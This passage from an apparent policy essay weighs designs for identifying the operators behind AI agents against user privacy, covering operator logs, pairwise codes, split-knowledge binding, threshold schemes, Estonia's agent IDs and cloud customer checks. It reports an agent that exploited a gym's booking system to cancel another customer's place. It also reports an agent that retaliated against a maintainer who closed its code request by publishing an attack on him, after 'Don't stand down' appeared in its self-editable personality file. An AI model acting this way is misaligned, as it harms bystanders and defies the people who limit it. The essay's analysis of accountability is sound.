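Harbour Desk could reduce the conflict by deleting conversations after 30 days and keeping, for six months, a table containing only instance references and account numbers. When the removal firm complains, it supplies the reference and its own copy of the signed request, which shows what the assistant sent, so Harbour Desk needs only the table to find the account. A thief who took the table would get random strings and account numbers, and a prosecutor who asked for everyone who contacted the clinic would learn nothing from it.

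Under this arrangement, Harbour Desk could no longer explain after 30 days why the assistant had misbehaved, or search for harm that no victim had noticed. The arrangement would not satisfy the EU's six-month rule for logs of high-risk systems once that rule applies. Ana's original email to the removal firm would also be harder to trace, because web signatures don't cover email. These drawbacks seem acceptable for ordinary enquiries, since keeping conversations only briefly protects every subscriber and detailed older records would help with very few complaints.

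The law could also require a good reason before Harbour Desk identifies a user. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a case about anonymous internet posts, a New Jersey appeals court required a company that wanted to identify its critics to try to notify them, specify the statements it objected to, and produce enough evidence to support its claim. The judge then had to weigh the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. An equivalent rule for agents would let the removal firm learn who sent 9,000 bogus bookings, but make it harder for the hospital to identify its critic through a weak lawsuit. Harbour Desk can resolve many complaints without disclosing a name to anyone.

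The rule also needs an independent person to apply it. OpenAI has lawyers who can challenge a request, but a company the size of Harbour Desk may comply with any official-looking letter, and its managers have little reason to risk a fine for one subscriber. A judge is the obvious choice to approve requests. SpruceID suggests that a bank or another regulated intermediary could hold the link between an agent and its user, and disclose it only under defined conditions. Whoever decides should normally tell the user, before disclosure if possible and afterwards if advance warning would ruin an investigation.

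These limits work best where courts are independent. They do little for a user whose own government, or whose operator's government, writes the rules for its own benefit. For that user, the only dependable protection is that nobody holds the information.

### A different code for each counterparty

Some designs reduce what each party knows. The easiest to add to the operator proposal is the pairwise pseudonymous identifier, a code that stays the same for one counterparty but is different for every other. Harbour Desk could produce such codes as follows:

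1. It gives Ana's account a random internal number and shows it to nobody.
2. When her assistant contacts the clinic, the software combines this number with the clinic's web address and a secret key to calculate a code, such as c91e.
3. When the assistant contacts the removal firm, the same calculation with the firm's address gives an unrelated code, such as 4b07.
4. When the assistant returns to the clinic, the calculation gives c91e again.

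A broker who has both codes but not the secret key can't tell that they belong to the same account. The clinic can still recognize a returning enquirer or block one who misbehaves.

Pairwise codes also help against a subscriber who deliberately floods the removal firm's form, starting a new instance for each request. The code belongs to his account, so all 9,000 requests would carry the same one, and a limit of five a day per code would stop the rest. He would have to open more accounts to get around the limit. A pairwise code therefore helps the firm limit abuse better than an instance number would, and it is more private for Ana.

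If Ana gives the clinic and the removal firm the same telephone number, a broker can still use it to match their records of her. If a subscriber sends one threat to each of five firms, the firms cannot tell that the threats came from the same person. Only Harbour Desk can connect the threats, so the firms depend on it to investigate.

The technique is already in use for people. OpenID Connect, a standard behind many buttons that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, allows each website to receive a different code for the same person. For agents, the technique is still a proposal. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a version from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. Each agent would register with a third party, which would tie it to a legally responsible person or organization and issue the identifier.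 Depending on the transaction's risk, a counterparty could ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask for parts of the agent's profile. A neutral party could hold the sensitive details in escrow and release them only through due legal process after an agent caused harm.

If Harbour Desk calculates the codes, it can identify Ana from them, and so can anyone who compels it or steals its key and records. Under the workshop's version, the registry or escrow holder could identify her too, which would help if Harbour Desk were uncooperative. But if the registry has to issue a new code for each counterparty, it might learn about every clinic and solicitor her assistant contacts, which is the kind of record the codes are meant to prevent. Hadfield and colleagues recognize that central registries can expose sensitive information and recommend collecting little of it.

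The proposal would also make certain parts of the agent's profile standard, including the identity of the person the agent acts for. This is in tension with the use of a pseudonym, which would protect very little if clinics and shops routinely asked for that identity. The registry would need firm rules on who may ask, and the operator's name would have to be an acceptable answer for ordinary enquiries.

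### Keeping the name and the agent in separate places

The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe goes further. One government body knows who a person is and another knows which agent belongs to that person's reference number, an arrangement they call split-knowledge binding. The system also uses pairwise codes, since the Ministry of Public Security's service would give any other organization a different reference for the same person.

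Once the link exists, the State Information Center issues the agent a signed credential showing that it belongs to a verified person or organization. The agent uses this credential to create a fresh proof for each request to a service that requires one. The service checks the proof and keeps it so it can later show which agent made the request. Because the Ministry's service holds only the names and the Center holds only the agents, a breach of either one alone would not reveal who is behind an agent.

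A legal authority can identify a user by compelling both bodies, and no technical safeguard stops an improper request that has the right paperwork. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace, and the system doesn't notify the user. He et al. acknowledge these limits and suggest independent oversight, published statistics on traces, and regular reviews of what tracing may be used for, none of which the system itself provides.

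Businesses can also learn more about users than the system's description might suggest. Each agent has a public identifier that is the same everywhere, so services can pool their records and follow the agent as the broker followed 7f3c. The identity system would not give them the user's name, but the agent's errands could reveal it. The Center can see all the agents linked to one person's reference, and it can blocklist that reference at the formal request of certain government agencies. He and colleagues say that nobody has yet settled which agencies qualify or how a blocked person could appeal.

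He and colleagues take seriously security researchers' long-standing warnings against building special access for governments, including the 2015 report *Keys Under Doormats*. Splitting the information addresses the worry that one database would be a tempting target, but not the worry that governments will find more uses for such a system once it exists. He and colleagues would choose between designs by asking whether the user has more to fear from companies or from the state. The Chinese design might suit someone avoiding advertisers, but it does not protect a nurse reporting a state hospital from the state, which runs both bodies.

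The Chinese design would be hard for Harbour Desk to copy in any case, because it has agents run on computers or cloud accounts that their owners control, so no operator reads the requests. Storing Ana's name elsewhere would protect it from someone who stole only Harbour Desk's files, but Harbour Desk would still see that someone had asked about the clinic, and the conversation might well include her name.

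The operator proposal has one advantage for victims. Under the Chinese design, someone defrauded by an anonymous agent must start a legal process to find out who is responsible. Under the operator proposal, the removal firm can complain to Harbour Desk straight away and may get its money back without anyone identifying a subscriber.

He and colleagues described a system that was built but not yet launched, though some of China's wider plan has already gone ahead. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report that officials issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries at a conference in July. This shows China has begun numbering agents, but not that anyone uses split-knowledge binding. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers but does not yet specify how to authenticate them,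 according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

Cryptographers have a stricter way to divide the power to unmask users, called a threshold scheme. A court, a data-protection regulator, an ombudsman and two other bodies might each hold part of a key, and any three of them would have to take part to recover a name. Two acting improperly could not recover it, whatever paperwork they had. He and colleagues concede that this protects better against abuse than their own design. But the five bodies have to keep their parts of the key safe for years, and three must be available whenever there is an urgent case. If one government appoints all five, their independence depends on that government's restraint.

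### Proving that a person exists

Ana could also prove that a verified person is behind a request without leaving a record that would let an investigator trace the request to her name. Her bank or government would check her identity once and put a signed credential on her phone. When the clinic asked for proof, the phone would send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a valid credential without revealing the credential itself. The phone could add a tag that stays the same each time Ana uses that clinic, so that she couldn't pose as several people there.

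If the designers do this properly, nobody, including the bank, can unmask Ana from the proof. They could build in an exception for courts, but this would bring back the questions about who holds the power to unmask her. The credential's format can also expose users. He and colleagues criticize the formats in the current specifications for the EU's digital identity wallet because the issuer's signature is the same every time someone shows the credential. An issuer that obtained a copy from a shop could recognize the signature and identify the customer. EU law forbids this kind of tracking without the user's permission, but the format doesn't prevent it.

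Governments and technology companies already issue digital credentials that people can hold on their phones. SpruceID says that more than 840 million people are eligible for one, up from about 65 million in 2021, though not all of them may have one. Using these credentials to vouch for agents is at a much earlier stage. In July 2026 Veratad, an identity-checking company, released an early version of a tool that gives a signed answer on whether a verified person authorized an agent's request, according to Biometric Update's *Veratad launches toolkit to verify human intent behind AI agents*. The announcement doesn't establish that the person stays unnamed, and a company that performs the check itself may well know who it checked.

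| Design | What the clinic sees | Who could unmask Ana | Use with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's name only | Harbour Desk Ltd | Harbour Desk, or anyone who compels or robs it | A few operators sign requests |
| Pairwise code from the operator | Harbour Desk Ltd and a code that only the clinic receives | The same parties | Proposed; in use for people's logins |
| Pairwise code from a registry | A code tied to a registered agent | The registry or escrow holder, under its rules, and possibly Harbour Desk | Proposed |
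| Split-knowledge binding | A lasting agent identifier and proof of a verified owner | An authority that compels both government bodies | Built; launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Threshold scheme | Proof of a verified owner | Any three of five key holders, for example | Research designs |
| Proof that a person exists | The proof and a tag for that clinic | Nobody, unless the format or an exception allows it | Proposed in this anonymous form |

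The table covers only what the identity systems reveal. In the Harbour Desk example, the company would still read Ana's requests under every design, and she could still include her name in a request.

A proof that nobody can trace also leaves a victim with nobody to pursue. The clinic could block the tag, but it wouldn't know whom to sue. Giving the operator's name along with the proof would reduce this problem, because the clinic could complain to Harbour Desk. Harbour Desk would have to decide whether to answer for subscribers it couldn't identify, and it might charge them more or limit what their agents could do.

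Requiring proof of personhood would also exclude some people. He and colleagues note that their system excludes anyone whose face the verification software fails to match, and that face recognition has failed more often for some demographic groups than for others. Ana can phone a clinic to ask about its opening hours without a passport or a face scan, and an operator's name lets her assistant do the same. This is a good reason to reserve the requirement for services where fake accounts do real damage.

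## Agents run by private individuals

Harbour Desk's name can be given in place of Ana's because Harbour Desk runs her assistant. When someone runs an agent on their own computer, there is no company between them and the agent. They write its instructions, choose its tools and give it its tasks, so they are both the operator and the end user. A rule that requires the operator to be named therefore requires their own name.

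The proposal does not cover private individuals, because it defines an operator as an organization. The EU AI Act similarly exempts personal use from a deployer's duties. But if websites come to expect a verified company behind every agent, they will treat an agent without one as suspect, whoever runs it. That would affect hobbyists, bookkeepers who never formed a company, and people who deliberately avoid identification, some for good reasons. It would also affect volunteers. For example, a volunteer at a food bank might run an agent on a laptop that fills in local bakeries' contact forms every evening to ask whether they have bread left over.

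### How common they are and what they can do

The best-known tool for running a personal agent is OpenClaw, which Willison (2026) describes as a free program that runs on the user's own device and connects to ordinary messaging apps. According to United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026), earlier tools required programming, whereas OpenClaw made agents available to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message.

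The available figures measure interest better than use. Sandbox Labs AI's *Lobster That Learned to Talk* (2026) reports that OpenClaw had 160,000 stars in February 2026 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A star is a kind of bookmark, and many people who leave one never install the program. Sandbox Labs AI also mentions 500,000 bot registrations, apparently on Moltbook, a social network for agents. One person can register many bots, and some accounts registered as bots are run by people. An early Tsinghua University study estimated that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of Moltbook's activity, according to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). That estimate covers activity, not accounts, so it doesn't show how many of the 500,000 registrations were people.

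People already trust personal agents with important tasks. According to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*, one of Estonia's e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital identity) uses Claude to deal with the tax office and manage bank accounts, and only occasionally has to enter a code himself. Such agents can also harm strangers. In August, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found a security hole in an Australian gym's booking system. The agent cancelled another customer's place on a waiting list, which moved its own user from fourth to third.

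The gym agent used Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic could have monitored it and closed the account. An owner can avoid this by running an open-weight model, which anyone may download. These models are now fairly close to the best. In September 2026 Xiaomi said that its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Artificial Analysis put the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 that month. The largest open models need far more memory than Bea's laptop has, so she would have to use a smaller, weaker one or rent a machine.

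An open model on a home computer also gives better privacy than Harbour Desk could offer. The nurse who wants to contact a newspaper could use one without leaving her request in any company's records. But there would also be no company that could notice misuse and stop it.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used code library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed it, as Willison recounts. The project requires a human in the loop for new code, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent behind the account, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

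Nobody claimed the agent at first. Shambaugh reconstructed its activity from GitHub's public data and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. The round-the-clock activity was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it did not show who had set the software up.

Six days after the attack, the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Shambaugh reports that the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's own data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment from another programmer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

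The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent could edit its own personality file, which OpenClaw calls a soul document, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared in it. Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without instructions, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. Nobody can check the operator's account.

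Shambaugh thinks the exact explanation matters little, because either way people can now produce personal attacks with little effort. It would matter to a court, which would treat an operator who ordered a defamatory post differently from one who carelessly let it happen. It matters less for deciding whom to hold accountable, because the operator set up the agent and could have switched it off at any time during those six days, no matter who wrote the post.

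There would have been no company name to verify in this case, but Shambaugh did not need one to get the agent stopped. He needed a working address for someone who could stop it, even if the address did not reveal their name. He already had a way to test anyone who claimed to be the operator. They would send him a unique key, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts to show that they controlled it. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

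He would have needed the operator's name to sue. GitHub probably held an email address and network addresses for the account, and a court could have ordered it to hand them over. That process is slow, and an operator who had planned for it could have made the records useless.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies could identify people who rent computers for their agents. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to keep records, report high-risk customers and check the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. The proposal was concerned with the development of the most powerful models, and customers below the threshold would be exempt.

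In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained certain large models. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025.

Chan and colleagues suggest in the visibility paper that if a cloud company noticed a very large deployment of agents, it could ask the customer for proof of identifiers or similar measures. This might catch someone running 100,000 agents. But a single agent that rents its model from another company does little computing of its own, so the cloud company would have trouble telling it from a small website. A threshold low enough to include MJ Rathbun would also include people who rent a server for a blog.

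Cloud companies usually have a customer's payment card on file, so an identity check would help most when the card is stolen or prepaid. It would not help with agents run on home computers. The burden would fall on all the other customers, because a few companies rent out most of the world's cloud computers. Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring those companies' customers would amount to monitoring much of society, and that the companies may not keep the information secure.

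### Refusing or slowing unidentified agents

Websites could instead refuse agents that lack an identifier, which would give owners a reason to get one. Matplotlib had a similar rule, which rejected code that no human took responsibility for. The rule kept the agent's code out, but the refusal provoked the attack, which the agent published on its own website, outside Shambaugh's control. Refusing agents protects a service from unwanted requests but does little about what they do elsewhere.

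An agent can also avoid the check by using a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest better tests to tell people from software, but these would have to keep improving as agents do, and an agent might use forged or stolen identity documents. They expect many owners to use the official channel anyway because it is faster and more reliable. Those who still used the slower route would include owners with something to hide.

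Slowing unidentified agents is gentler. If the bakery's website made each one wait ten minutes, Bea would hardly notice, since she only needs an answer by evening. Someone sending 9,000 bogus requests one after another would need 62 days, but only 15 hours with 100 copies of the agent working at once. A delay therefore works much better against a single faulty agent than against a person who can start more of them.

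### Free certificates

Bea could easily get an identifier if it were free. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections. The website's software requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sets it a small task that only someone in control of the site could complete, then issues the certificate automatically. This helped make encryption normal across the web.

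A similar service for agents could have Bea's software sign a random string, as Singh's registry would, and then issue a certificate for her public key. Her agent would show the certificate to each bakery.

The bakery could then recognize Bea's agent from one evening to the next, raise its limits after a few weeks without problems, or block it. If the certificate included a contact address that the service had tested, the bakery could also report a fault. Like Shambaugh's test with the unique key, the certificate proves only that somebody controls the key. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a key doesn't show which program is using it, so a thief who copied Bea's key could run a malicious agent as hers.

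Free certificates are also easy to replace. If each one took ten seconds to get, one computer could collect 8,640 a day, so blocking one would not stop an attacker. The certificate service could limit each web domain to one agent. At ten dollars a domain, Bea would pay ten dollars, and someone who wanted 8,640 certificates would pay $86,400. But an attacker who needs only one certificate, as MJ Rathbun would have, would pay no more than Bea.

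### Binding an agent to a person

The most demanding response ties each agent to a person whose identity someone has checked. Estonia, where most people already have a digital identity, has gone furthest in planning this. In June 2026 its government said it would create "AI ID codes" so that agents could act for people, companies or organizations within set limits. For example, an agent could be allowed to view data but not change it, or to make payments up to a fixed amount (Government of Estonia, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026).

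By October, Estonia had narrowed its plan. According to ERR News, only private individuals could register an agent at first, and each could register only one. The code would belong to the person, and a central database would show which agent acted for whom. This order is the reverse of an operator-based scheme, which would start with companies and add private individuals later.

No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, though the Government Office did. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, called the draft contradictory and dangerous. Its main technical complaint was that registering an agent achieves nothing unless the agent can also prove its identity as securely as an Estonian can with an ID card. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* reports that the data protection regulator also questioned what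 a register entry could prove. UA.News' *Estonia criticizes bill on registering AI agents* reports that the government still planned to send the bill to parliament in early November.

Mõtsküla, in *AI agents need collars, not passports*, argues that an agent needs a tag showing that it is an agent, what it may do, and which person or company answers for it, rather than an identity of its own. His version improves on the government's because it can also name a company. Harbour Desk's agents would carry the company's name, but Bea's agent would still carry Bea's name.

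Bea loses almost no privacy this way when she deals with the state. The tax office already knows whose return it is processing, and a separate code would let it distinguish her from her agent. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project of Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), addresses how a public service checks what the agent may do. Bea would lose more privacy if private businesses also started asking for the code, as the minister's description allows. A bakery doesn't need to know who is asking about bread, and a sexual health clinic has even less reason to ask. The limit of one agent per person would also force Bea to choose between an agent for the food bank and one for herself.

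Binding Agent ID, a prototype by Lin and colleagues, hides the owner's name but requires the owner to register a face scan. The agent stores the scan, and the software compares the owner's face with it before sensitive actions. An approved institution checks that the owner is a real person, and a zero-knowledge proof lets the owner register without publishing a name. A public blockchain then records a code for the owner, a list of the owner's agents, and a fingerprint of each agent's program and settings. When the agent contacts another party, it proves that its owner passed the face check and that it is running the registered program.

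In Shambaugh's case, if the registered settings had included the soul document, every change to it would have required a new dated entry, so investigators could have seen when "Don't stand down" appeared. The face check would have helped less, because an operator who wanted to be left alone would have been unlikely to mark blog posts as a sensitive action.

The proofs are slow to produce. On an Apple laptop, the face check took 15 seconds, the settings check 31, and each step of the agent's work about 40, so proving a three-step task took nearly three minutes. The recipient could check the finished proof in under a tenth of a second. Each step also added about 250 kilobytes to the proof. If that growth continued, the proof for an agent that took 1,000 steps, as one running for days easily might, would reach about 250 megabytes.

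The public record is the bigger problem for Bea. Anyone can see which agents share a code, and removing an agent doesn't erase its history. If she gives her name to a shop her agent deals with, the shop can connect that name to the food bank's agent and any other agent she has registered. A different pseudonymous code for each counterparty would avoid this, but somebody would usually still have a record linking the codes to her name.

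Vendors such as Shufti and Veratad offer simpler versions. *Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026), a draft, sets the goal of having a responsible human behind every agent without any identifier that others could use to track that person. It defines no protocol for achieving this.

All of these designs remove much of what people like Bea gain from running their own agents. Ana trusts one company with her identity and can hide among its 40,000 subscribers, while the nurse who runs her own agent trusts nobody and leaves no record. If websites made the nurse register in person, she would have an identity record that Ana's clinic never asks for, and no other subscribers to hide among.

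| Response | What others gain | Cost to Bea | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by cloud companies | A checked name behind a rented computer | An identity check, if she rents one | Use a home computer or a provider that doesn't check |
| Refusing or slowing unidentified agents | Fewer unwanted requests | Lost access or a short wait | Use the site as a person would |
| Free certificates | A key they can recognize or block, perhaps with an address | A few minutes, or a few dollars a year | Get another certificate |
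| Binding to a verified person | Somebody who must answer | Her anonymity, and possibly a face scan | Pay someone else to register, or use sites that don't ask |

### Who gets shut out

If websites found all this too complicated and accepted agents only from verified companies, Bea could form a company and pass a business check for about 520 dollars, the price the pension fraudster paid for Brindle. The fraudster would treat that as a small business expense. A food bank would probably stop using its own agent and subscribe to a large operator's service.

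Chan and colleagues give several reasons to worry about that pressure. The remaining operators might log far more than their users want, either because a government demands it or because the operators have too much influence over the people who write the rules. Their agents also might not suit everyone. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who needs an agent that works in a language with little training data. The Institute of the Estonian Language found that models vary in their command of Estonian and that cheaper ones often do worse. A volunteer group in Estonia might be better served by a model adapted to Estonian than by whichever assistant the websites accept.

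Depending on a few operators also makes their mistakes more serious. An operator that wrongly closed Bea's account would cut her off from every website that refuses other agents. A fault shared by all of one operator's agents would affect a larger share of the public.

It would also weaken the operator proposal. The threat of blocking works best against small operators, as the flooded booking form showed, so a rule that pushes people towards the largest operators makes accountability harder to enforce.

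Most people already rent their assistants from companies, and probably would whatever the rules were, because running one's own takes time and some skill. A strict rule would therefore affect few people, but they include those with the most to lose from depending on a company, such as the nurse and speakers of neglected languages. They are also the people most likely to build alternatives if the large operators' terms get worse.

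### What would still work against someone determined to hide

One reply is to keep the standards voluntary. Chan and colleagues think this would show where identifiers are useful before anyone makes them compulsory, though they accept that it would not reveal malicious use. They also suggest that the law could be more lenient with people who run their own agents and follow the standards, much as US regulators may reduce fines for companies that followed recognized standards for health data. This might suit someone like the operator in Shambaugh's case, who eventually came forward anonymously, but it would give no incentive to people who expect never to be found.

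Websites could also accept unidentified agents but give them less access. The removal firm might take a total of 20 booking requests a day from all of them. The limit has to be shared because, as before, an attacker could get around a per-agent limit by starting more agents. If he sent his 9,000 requests on a day when ten hobbyists sent one each, the 60 Harbour Desk customers would get through as usual and the firm would have only 20 extra requests to read. But each hobbyist would have about a one in 450 chance of getting through, so one attacker could shut out almost everyone in Bea's position.

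The strongest reply is to require identification only for high-risk actions, as suggested earlier for harmful projects split among several operators. This works whether or not anyone detects the agent, since an attacker who wants dangerous chemicals has to deal with a supplier. He can still use a stolen identity or try another supplier, so the check has to be good and most suppliers have to make it. Chan and colleagues add that business uses may deserve attention before personal ones, and that regulators could limit the duty to businesses above a certain size. That would spare Bea and probably the bookkeeper, though a fraudster could claim the same exemption.

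None of these checks would have stopped the attack on Shambaugh, because it required nothing high-risk. The agent needed only a free account and somewhere to publish, and a rule requiring identification for those would cover almost everything people do online. Shambaugh wants platforms to have a duty to enforce rules on identifying agents. A narrower duty on hosting companies would help victims more quickly. A host can take down a defamatory post without knowing who wrote it, forward the complaint to whoever controls the account, and keep the sign-up records in case a court asks for them. An operator who publishes from a rented server abroad and pays with a stolen card could escape even that, as people who defame others anonymously without AI already can.
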